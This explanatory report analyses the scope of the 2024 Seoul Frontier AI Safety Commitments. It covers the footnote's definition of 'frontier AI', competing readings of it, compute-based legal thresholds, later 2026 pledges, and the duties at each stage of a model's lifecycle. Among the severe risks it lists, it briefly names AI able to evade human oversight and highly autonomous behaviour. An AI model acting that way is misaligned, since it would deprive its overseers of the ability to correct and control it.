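# Which AI models and releases the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments cover

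## What are the Seoul commitments, and what does a company owe if a model is covered?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, often called the Seoul commitments, are voluntary pledges by artificial intelligence (AI) companies. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted. Sixteen companies signed up that day, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each company promises to assess its most advanced models for severe risks, to decide beforehand how much risk it would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below that level. The pledges apply only to "frontier AI", which roughly means general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

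The Seoul meeting was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's press release from the opening day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the original signatories. Nine were American companies, namely Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other seven were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and Naver, China's Zhipu.ai, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 7 February 2025 officials added more names to the official page for the text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese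 developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. The UK and South Korean governments held the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page, though press reports sometimes give the wrong date. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, placed it in February 2024.

Nobody enforces the pledges. The text provides for no penalties or inspections, and no body decides whether a company has kept its word or whether the commitments cover a given model. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report prepared for the summits, welcomed the pledges in the government's press release and said regulation would have to accompany them. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require the kind of document that the Seoul signatories promised to publish (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026,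 *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). Those laws apply regardless of what the Seoul text covers. Companies have also signed newer, separate voluntary pledges, including a White House accord of 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) and the Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse reported on in December 2026 in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

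### Models, systems, model cards and open weights

Most of the Seoul text concerns "models or systems", which are different things. An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. An AI system is a usable product that combines one or more models with other software, such as a chat window, web access or a filter against harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to an interface and other components. The difference matters for safety because a filter is part of the system, so the same model may be fairly safe inside one product and much less safe outside it.

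Deployment means putting a system to use. The Seoul text does not define the word, but Bengio and colleagues count a company's internal use of its own systems as deployment, along with use by customers or the public.

A model card, or system card, is the report a developer publishes about a model or product. It usually explains how the developer trained the model, how the model performed in tests before release and what its known limits are. Bengio and colleagues describe publishing these cards as common practice. The term does not appear in the Seoul text, but a card is the obvious place for a company to report most of what the text commits it to making public.

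Companies also differ in how they make a model available. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats "open-weight" as the more accurate label because most releases leave out the training data and training software. A company can publish a model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward, so a signatory has only one chance to judge whether an open-weight model is too risky to release.

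### The text in order

The document opens with the companies' promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they do so by publishing a safety framework on severe risks. In this framework, a company explains how it tests for such risks and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) the Seoul commitments drew on these. The signatories agreed to publish theirs by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company may change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly.

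The commitments do not define "severe". A day later, governments gave examples in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the European Union signed. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* summarises these as AI that meaningfully helps non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that can evade human oversight. The Ministerial Statement places no duty on companies, but most of the company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues reviewed cover similar dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and highly autonomous behaviour.

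The companies also commit to follow eight current best practices. They will attack their own models to find dangerous weaknesses (red-teaming) and have outsiders do the same. They will work toward sharing information, protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, encourage third parties to report flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. They will prioritise research on societal risks and build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges. They also promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", which is the practice that matters most for disputes over individual releases. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had accepted nearly the same wording in a G7 code of conduct in October 2023.

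Eight numbered paragraphs make up the rest. Paragraphs I to V concern the management of risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern openness to outsiders. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has the full wording. In condensed form:

- I. Companies assess the risks of their frontier models or systems across the AI lifecycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
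- II. They set thresholds, meaning the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and they check whether a model or system has breached those levels or is coming close.
- III. They explain how they will choose and apply the safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
- IV. They set out what they will do if a model or system reaches a threshold, which includes continuing only if they judge the remaining risk to be below it and, in the extreme, not developing or deploying the model at all.
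- V. They keep investing in their ability to do what paragraphs I to IV describe.
- VI. They adhere to paragraphs I to V, and they assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for that purpose.
- VII. They inform the public about how they are implementing paragraphs I to VI, except where this would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, and they share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate.
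- VIII. They explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing the risks, in judging the safety framework and in checking whether the company follows it.

The qualifier "as appropriate" softens the duties to assess a model during training and to consult governments. Paragraph VIII contains the words "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy that paragraph by saying so.

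### Duties for each model and duties for the company

Some of these commitments apply separately to each frontier model. The company has to assess a model's risks before deploying it, compare the model with the company's thresholds, and monitor how close it comes to them. If the risks are too high, the company has to reduce them, and if it cannot reduce them enough, it has to withhold the model from deployment or stop developing it. The best practices of red-teaming and public reporting also apply to each model, since a company can only test or describe particular models and systems.

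Other commitments apply to the company as a whole, whatever it releases. It must publish a framework, set thresholds, assign responsibility, keep improving its methods and explain the role of outsiders. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but the rest is harder to verify from outside. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, marked paragraphs V and VI "too meta to evaluate".

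Paragraphs II and IV each combine company-wide duties with duties that apply to each model. A company may set its thresholds once and revise them occasionally, but testing against them recurs with each model. In paragraph IV, companies mostly commit to "set out explicit processes they intend to follow", which a company can do without having a dangerous model. Its last sentence, however, is a direct promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds. Paragraph VI obliges the company to adhere to the earlier paragraphs, which is the best textual basis for holding it to its written processes for each new model.

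Each company writes its own thresholds, so how demanding the threshold check is depends on the company. A footnote lets companies base thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards already in place or the deployment setting. The only condition is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues list the companies' thresholds side by side. Under Meta's framework, the company does not release a model at the "High" level and stops development at the "Critical" level. Under OpenAI's, the company halts further development at the "Critical" level until its safeguards and security controls meet a set standard.

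Anterola and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds in three frameworks and found that they measure different things. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much additional harm would result, while Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Two signatories with equally capable models can both carry out paragraph II in good faith and reach different conclusions about whether they owe anything further.

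The duties have still had practical effects. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

### When a company must publish

The Seoul text sets a deadline for only one promise, the safety framework, which is due by the summit in France. Under paragraph I, a company must assess a model before deploying it, but the document doesn't say when the company must publish the results. The best-practice entry on public reporting has no date, and paragraph VII calls for transparency about the implementation of the commitments in general, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrecy. A company could finish its tests before a launch and publish the model card some weeks later without missing a stated deadline.

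The Seoul text sets no timeline for publishing a report on a model's limitations, so critics of a late report have to argue from the purpose of the pledge. They can argue, with some force, that such a report is most useful on the day people start to use the model. According to Nolan, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in August 2025 of breaking the commitments with a late report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and asked the company to commit to a set timeline for future reports. Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments.

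### Why coverage matters

The duties for individual models apply only to frontier AI, because a footnote limits all references to "AI models or systems" in the document to frontier ones. For any other model, the Seoul text does not require a signatory to assess risks, compare them with thresholds or publicly report capabilities and limitations, and Paragraph IV cannot oblige it to hold the model back. The signatory still owes the public a framework and an explanation of how it governs itself, because those promises apply to the whole company. If a company launches a large model and a cheaper, weaker one on the same day, and only the large one is frontier AI, it owes the assessment, threshold check and reporting for the large model. For the weaker one, it owes only what the law or its own framework may demand. No outside body determines which models are covered, so the company decides, in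 the first instance, which of its models are frontier AI.

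## What does the text mean by "frontier AI"?

The Seoul commitments define "frontier AI" only in a footnote. In AGORA's copy of the text, the footnote limits the term to general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They must also be "highly capable" and able to handle "a wide variety of tasks". The footnote gives no score, date or example, so a signatory has to work out whether the commitments cover one of its models from the footnote's wording and from earlier definitions that resemble it.

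### The footnote phrase by phrase

The words "highly capable" add little to the definition if a model must also match the most advanced ones, because any such model is already highly capable. They would matter if the rest of the definition were read more loosely. For instance, if each company could compare a new model with its own earlier ones, "highly capable" would be the only phrase excluding a company whose models are all weak.

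"General-purpose" and "a wide variety of tasks" mean much the same thing. Both exclude narrow AI, meaning programs for one kind of job, such as forecasting the weather or composing music, even when those programs are dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites a drug-discovery program that other researchers set to look for poisons instead of medicines. It generated more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. The Seoul text does not cover such a program. The paper's own definition excludes it too, on the grounds that more targeted rules suit it better. That definition does make an exception that the Seoul footnote lacks, by including a general model if someone could adapt it to pose a severe risk in a single field.

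The footnote covers "models or systems", so it includes finished products as well as the trained models inside them. It compares both only with "the most advanced models". A product built on a middling model could therefore count as frontier AI if web search, software tools and extra computing time brought it up to the level that the best models reach unaided. This wording avoids a weakness of the EU's AI Act, which attaches its duties to models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the Act's use of the word "models" has become a liability, now that systems and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) may be replacing models as significant sources of risk.

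Under the "match or exceed" wording, a company that catches up with the best model has the same obligations as the company that got there first. But the footnote doesn't specify how far a model can trail the leader and still count as a match. Developers measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and two models rarely get identical scores across a range of them. A company whose model trails the leader by one point can maintain under this wording either that it has matched the leader or that it hasn't.

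"The most advanced models" is the least specific part of the definition. The plural suggests a leading group, but the text doesn't indicate how large the group is. The footnote also doesn't specify whether the group includes models that companies have built but not yet released. If it does, nobody can tell where the cutoff is, because each company knows only its own unreleased models. The phrase could also refer to the best models at the time of signing or at the time of a new release, and to the best in the industry or the best that the company itself has.

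### Where the wording came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early definition. A frontier model had to come close to, or exceed, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and it had to differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Shevlane and colleagues reasoned that stronger models offer more ways to cause harm and that researchers understand unfamiliar models less well. The government definitions that followed dropped the novelty requirement. If a company reproduced a rival's leading model with the same design and abilities, the copy would not be a frontier model under the 2023 definition, but it would "match" the original under the Seoul footnote.

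In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues instead defined the term by potential danger. They applied it to very capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples include enabling a non-expert to make biological weapons and evading human control. They wrote "could" because many safety measures have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They suggested treating an advance on the state of the art as a practical sign that a model might be dangerous.

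The drawback, which they acknowledged, is that someone has to estimate how dangerous a model is before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some co-authors preferred to define frontier development by the pursuit of novel and broad capabilities, and the Seoul text is closer to that definition. Its footnote classifies a model by its capabilities relative to other models. The company assesses danger later, when it compares the model with its thresholds.

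Governments and companies were meanwhile writing their own definitions. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, all of which later signed in Seoul. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the promises about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which it identifies as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The Center for a New American Security pointed out at the time that this excluded systems only as capable as GPT-4, along with narrower systems (CNAS, 2023). In the same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body. Their announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), similarly defines frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Under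 either definition, a model that only matched the most capable existing models would not count as a frontier model.

The White House soon changed its wording. In September 2023 eight more companies signed, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, which are also Seoul signatories. For that round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covers generative models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The eight headings stayed the same, so the change is easy to miss, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions. The new signatories may explain the change. Adobe and Salesforce were hardly competing to build the world's strongest general-purpose model, so the July wording would have required almost nothing of them.

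The definition in the Seoul footnote comes most directly from the UK's preparations for the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and credits existing definitions by civil society groups and companies. This definition includes the word "today's" and covers only models. It is broader than the July definitions from Washington and the Forum because it includes models that match the most advanced ones. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gives the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, and adds that other technologies might underpin frontier AI in the future.

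At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a broader definition. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) keeps the comparison with "today's most advanced models" but also covers "relevant specific narrow AI" with capabilities that could cause harm. Six months later, the Seoul text again covered only general-purpose AI. It kept "match or exceed", dropped "today's" and added "or systems".

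The rest of the Seoul document draws more on American sources. Its eight best practices follow the eight White House commitments in the same order and often in the same words. The drafters adopted the American list but neither of the American scope clauses, both of which were public by then. This is decent evidence that they wanted a different scope, although it doesn't show how they understood the one they chose.

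### Four ways to read the comparison

On one reading, a model counts as frontier AI if it is about as capable overall as the best in the industry. This is the most natural sense of the words, and it has precedents in the "average capabilities" of Shevlane and colleagues and the "overall more powerful" of the July 2023 pledge. But averaging capabilities would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them, as Shevlane and colleagues concede in a footnote. Under the Seoul commitments, the company that built the model makes those calls.

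A reading that is stricter for companies would count any general-purpose model that equals the best in a single capability. This has some appeal because some severe risks arise in one field at a time. Someone who wants to make a pathogen cares about a model's skill at biology, not translation, so a model that is excellent at biology but poor elsewhere might deserve the full assessment. One objection is that Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities combined, which a single score would miss. Another is that, with enough benchmarks, almost any model ranks first in something, perhaps a test in a language its developer specialises in, without presenting any unusual danger.

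The own-best reading compares a company's models with its own best, as the White House did in September 2023. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia had therefore already accepted a version of it before they agreed to the Seoul text. That text also refers repeatedly to signatories and "their frontier AI models", as though each had some, and it would be odd to collect signatures from companies that the main duties don't cover. A company can also apply this reading without knowing anything about its rivals. The plain wording counts against it, because the footnote refers to "the most advanced models" without adding "its own", though the drafters could have copied that addition from an American text.

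The May 2024 reading fixes the standard at the level of the best models on the day of signing. In its favor, a promise often takes its meaning from when it was made, and a fixed standard is easier to apply than a moving one. But as models improve, this reading covers more of them each year, until nearly every new general-purpose model counts, however small and cheap. That fits poorly with British policy at the time. The UK government's guide for companies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, addresses "a very small number of AI organisations at the cutting edge". The disappearance of "today's" also counts against this reading, because that word could have tied the comparison to the date of the document.

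The overall reading has the strongest support, provided that "match" includes models slightly behind the leader. If "match" meant strictly equal, the reading would cover only one or two models at any time, and the plural "models" would make little sense. The own-best reading is the strongest alternative because of the White House precedent.

### An example with invented scores

A simplified example shows why the choice between these readings matters. Suppose two tests, one of coding and one of science, measure everything relevant about a model. The best model of May 2024 scored 50 on each. Today's best overall model, the leader, scores 90 in coding and 88 in science, an average of 89. The company that makes the leader also makes models A and B, while model C is another company's best model. The table applies each reading with no allowance for near misses.

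| Model | Coding | Science | Average | Equals the industry's best overall | Equals the best in one capability | Is its maker's best | Equals the best of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 60 | 76 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | No | No | No | Yes |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

On the overall reading, A falls 13 points short of the leader when the two tests count equally. Its maker could narrow the gap by giving coding more weight, but coding would have to make up more than 93 per cent of the total before A drew level. B trails the leader on both tests, so it falls between three and five points short under any weighting. Whether the commitments cover B therefore depends on how large a gap still counts as a "match". An allowance of five points would include B, but an allowance of two would not.

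Under the single-capability reading, A counts as frontier AI because it beats the leader at coding, but B does not. This is awkward, because B is much better at science and would probably be more useful to someone trying to make a weapon. Counting models within three points of the leader would fix this, because B would then qualify on its science score.

The own-best reading covers C but not A or B, so the weakest of the three models is the only one its maker has to assess. If a third company had made B, it would have to assess B as its own best model, even though B's capabilities would be the same. The May 2024 reading covers all three models and would cover any model with 50 points on each test.

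The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the four companies founded in 2023, has since rewritten its definition, and the new version handles near misses better than the other tests. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, a general-purpose model is a frontier model if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on a range of ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. If the best of those older models scored 72 on both tests, B would clearly pass, A would pass on its average, and C would fail by two points.

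The Frontier Model Forum describes this definition as intentionally wider than the current state of the art, so that more companies can contribute to its work. Unlike the Seoul footnote, the definition gives a date for the comparison and a fixed limit on how far behind a model may be, measured in months instead of points. The Forum adopted it to decide who may become a member. It does not bind Seoul signatories, though a company in doubt could reasonably borrow it.

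### A line that moves

On every reading except the May 2024 one, the threshold for frontier AI rises whenever someone releases a better model. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that frontier AI is "a dynamic category". In the invented example, a model with scores of 50 and 50 was at the frontier in May 2024. Its abilities have not changed, but its average is now 39 points below the leader's, and it counts as frontier only if its maker has no better model.

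If a model is no longer among the most advanced, the company still had to assess it before deployment, but the text contains no rule for what happens afterwards. The company could argue that its duties to monitor the model and keep it within the thresholds lapse at that point. The opposing argument is that the company took on these duties for that particular model when it was frontier AI, and nothing in the text ends them. The second argument seems better, since a duty to monitor makes little sense if a competitor's launch can end it.

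There is a reasonable case for letting the definition of "frontier AI" change over time. Researchers learn more about a model the longer people use it, which was one reason Shevlane and colleagues worried most about the newest ones. An old model also adds little danger when anyone can use a stronger one. Anderljung and colleagues note that society's defences may improve until a once worrying model no longer belongs in the category.

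The case against defining frontier AI by rank is that some dangers depend on what a model can do, however it compares with others. If a model can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon, it can still do so after ten better models have come out. Anderljung and colleagues note that better tools and prompting techniques can even make a released model more dangerous than it was in testing. When the leading models improve quickly, a capable model falls behind them sooner, so rapid progress could leave a larger number of dangerous models outside the definition than slow progress would.

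The definition is also hard to apply to new models because the footnote doesn't specify when to compare them with others. The comparison could be made at the start of training, at the end of training or on the day of release. Suppose a company plans to launch what is currently the strongest model next month, but a rival releases a stronger one a week before the launch. On a strict reading, the company's model is no longer frontier AI. Comparing at the start of training is especially hard because nobody knows a model's scores before it exists, yet paragraph I calls for a risk assessment before training "as appropriate". A company can only apply the definition to a planned model by forecasting both its own result and those of its competitors.

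A signatory that trails the field may have no covered model, as is the case for C's maker on the overall reading. Such a company would owe only the company-wide promises, and might never have to carry out the assessments described in its own safety framework. Similarly, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House pledges and found that some promises suited some signatories badly, such as the promise to protect model weights for firms that largely do not develop models. They recommended writing commitments for particular companies or layers of the industry, and stating clearly what evidence would satisfy each commitment.

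No official list identifies which models count as frontier AI under the Seoul commitments. The White House named five models in July 2023, and the UK gave examples before the Bletchley summit. The UK government also said then that it was working to identify where the frontier lay and where it might move. The Seoul text contains no examples and assigns no institution to supply them. A signatory can therefore say that a new model is not a frontier model, as OpenAI did in 2025 with GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1.

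### Fixed lines based on computing power

Laws, by contrast, most commonly define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, according to Third Way's *What are frontier AI models*. This is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 has one of 10^26, ten times higher, as did an executive order on AI that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked.

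Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as Caputo explains, the regulator presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to the class with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A model can also enter that class if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or the European Commission decides that it has them. In California, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the European presumption but would not be a frontier model in California.

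Neither threshold depends on what competitors do, so a model does not stop counting as frontier when a better one appears. A company can also tell in advance which side of each threshold a planned model will fall on, since it has to budget for the computation. Anderljung and colleagues considered it essential for regulation that a model can be classified before training. They drew on earlier legal work arguing that definitions should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible.

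The definition in the Seoul footnote is flexible and a lay reader can understand it, but it is neither precise nor easy to apply. A threshold measured in computing operations is exact and easy to check, at least for the company, but it goes out of date and is only indirectly related to danger.

Caputo argues that the connection between training computation and ability has weakened. Until recently, the surest way to build a stronger model was a larger pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples. More computation led fairly reliably to better performance, so a regulator could estimate a model's abilities from the size of the run. Companies have since found other ways to improve models. They train them further to reason through problems step by step, and they let them use more computation during inference,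 when the finished model answers a question.

A count that stops at pretraining misses the computation used in later training and in inference. The Act does refer to the cumulative computation used in training, but Caputo thinks one would have to stretch those words quite far to cover what now makes models capable. SB 53 partly answers this objection by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including what a developer adds to an earlier model, but it doesn't count inference. If one company gave a model a second to answer and another gave the same model an hour, the second company's product might be far more capable, although the training figure would be identical.

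Some of that argument's premises are out of date. Caputo was writing in early 2025, when press reports suggested that the leading companies were getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. The objection still holds if pretraining keeps delivering gains, as long as capability can also grow without it. An older problem is that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, as Anderljung and colleagues expected. A model below a fixed computation threshold today may therefore be as capable as one that was above it two years ago.

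The Seoul definition avoids these objections because it depends on what a model or system can do, not on how the company built it. A developer that caught up with the leaders through clever training and long inference would have a frontier system, regardless of how many operations it used. Conversely, if C's maker had used 10^26 operations on its disappointing model, the European presumption would apply, but on the overall reading the Seoul commitments would not cover the model. The drawback of the Seoul definition is that an outsider cannot check the classification with one number.

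### How the 2026 pledges describe their coverage

Accounts of several 2026 pledges suggest that they give signatories no clearer test of what counts as frontier AI, although the companies making them had worked with the Seoul wording for two years. The most relevant is the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. Companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, and an independent board committee is to review reports on how well the controls work. The article does not define a frontier model or give a threshold for one, even though "frontier" is in the commitment's title.

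Hiscott and Hendrycks describe an accord with the same date and the same six signatories, evidently the same agreement, which President Trump published as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". That title is no clearer about what the agreement covers. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that the president uses the term for AI in general. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the agreement a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions of frontier governance unanswered.

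The lack of a reported definition may matter less here than it does for Seoul. According to LaCasse, the White House's AI task force expects the companies to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. A company can meet these deadlines without deciding which of its models are frontier models. The question will come up once the evaluators start work and somebody has to choose which models they evaluate.

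The same administration does have a term for the models within scope of another document, "covered frontier models". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in early August 2026 officials completed a voluntary framework for developers of these models. They declined to make it public, so readers cannot compare its scope with that of the Seoul footnote.

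The Paris Call of November 2026 uses a vaguer term than the Seoul wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) expresses a shared interest in "advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe, secure and widely available, and "advanced" doesn't compare a model with others. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

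The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 take the widest approach. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit focused on UK-US relations, drafted the ten principles after King Charles III brought the companies together in Scotland. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to LaCasse, developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse mentions no restriction to frontier models, and the aims concern AI in general, including its effect on the environment. If the companies also understand the principles to cover all their models, a signatory could not avoid them by calling a model "not frontier". It is unclear whether the principles are binding, and they include little as specific as the risk assessment that the Seoul text requires for frontier models.

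## Which stages of a model's life do the commitments cover?

A company plans a frontier model, trains it, has its own staff try it, sometimes gives a few customers early access, releases it and eventually retires it. The Seoul commitments are firmer at some of these stages than at others, mostly because of one sentence in paragraph I. In AGORA's copy of the text, it commits signatories to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

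### The firm part and the discretionary part

The sentence requires the company, without qualification, to assess risks across the lifecycle and to make one of those assessments before it deploys the model. The words "as appropriate" apply only to the periods before and during training, when the company decides whether an assessment is worth making. Since "including" introduces examples, the sentence also covers stages it doesn't name, such as the months after a release.

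The lenient reading fits paragraph I better when that paragraph is taken alone, because specific words normally limit general ones and the drafters had no reason to add a qualifier that changed nothing. A strict reader could still argue that the firm duty already covers training, since training is part of any lifecycle, and that "as appropriate" affects only the method. Later paragraphs restrict some of the freedom that the lenient reading gives.

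The Seoul text does not define "lifecycle". The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a good guide to the usual meaning. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation to which both summit hosts belong, revised it on 3 May 2024, less than three weeks before the Seoul announcement. It lists seven phases: planning and design, collecting data, building or adapting the model, testing, making the system available for use, operating and monitoring it, and retiring it. The phases often repeat and need not come in order. The Seoul text doesn't cite this list, so it is only evidence of ordinary usage. But deployment is just one of the seven phases, so the word "lifecycle" counts against reading the commitments as covering only the moment of release. The fifth phase, making the system available for use, doesn't specify who the users must be, so it could include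 use by a company's own employees.

### Before training

The duty to assess risks is weakest before training. There is no model to test, and a company can only forecast the planned model's abilities from the amount of computation, the data and the results of earlier models. One firm promise, in paragraph IV, does apply this early. Companies commit not to develop a model whose risks would stay above the thresholds. A company that never made a forecast could not know when that promise applied.

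Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, reads paragraph I together with paragraph VII, on transparency, to work out what a conscientious signatory might do at this stage. Before a large training run, the company could tell the public or its home government when the run will start and end, how much computation it will use, what the data contain, what level of capability it expects and who will test the result. Computation, data and duration together give a rough prediction of ability, so they can be used to check the company's forecast. For example, a forecast of modest abilities would look odd for a run that uses an enormous amount of computation. The data also matter because a model trained on biological sequences may acquire skills useful for making weapons.

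Companies may object that such disclosures let competitors infer their costs and release dates. Belfield replies that paragraph VII calls for weighing commercial harm against the benefit to society, and that companies can give governments sensitive information in confidence. The paperwork should also take little work, since a company planning a run already has the information. Such disclosures would be a good way to carry out the commitments, but the text doesn't require anyone to announce a training run, and it calls for early assessment and sharing with governments only "as appropriate".

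### During training

Once training starts, paragraphs II and IV limit the company's discretion. Under paragraph II, it monitors how close a model is to a threshold. Under paragraph IV, it sets out processes to "further develop" a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below the thresholds. That judgment would be hard to make without examining the partly trained model. Belfield adds that training runs sometimes produce surprises, so a forecast made before the run is not enough. A signatory can probably choose how often to test during training, but it can't ignore signs that a model is nearing a threshold.

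Most safety frameworks are more specific than paragraph I. METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks specify when the company will evaluate its models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The exceptions were Cohere's, Nvidia's and xAI's. Eight set conditions for halting development, and OpenAI's safeguards for "Critical" models apply "irrespective of deployment plans".

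Training also produces weights that somebody could steal. Paragraph III gives "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of the safeguards a company has to explain, and the list of best practices includes investment in protecting "proprietary and unreleased" weights. "Unreleased" most likely describes the weights themselves, so it would still apply when a company sells access to a model through a website but keeps the weights on its own servers. On that reading, the protection would run from the first saved version of a model until the company publishes or deletes its weights. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include measures to secure model weights.

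### Internal deployment

Companies often have their own staff use a model before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. It differs from development because the system is already doing useful work, such as writing software or analysing user data. This period can last for months, and some models never leave the company. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, according to the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised May 2026).

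Internal use can also begin before training ends. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. During late-stage training, the company gave its staff several unfinished versions for provisional use, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". This overlap complicates paragraph I, which makes assessment discretionary during training and mandatory before deployment. If internal use is deployment, a company in this position must carry out an assessment before it gives staff the first version, whatever it considers appropriate for training.

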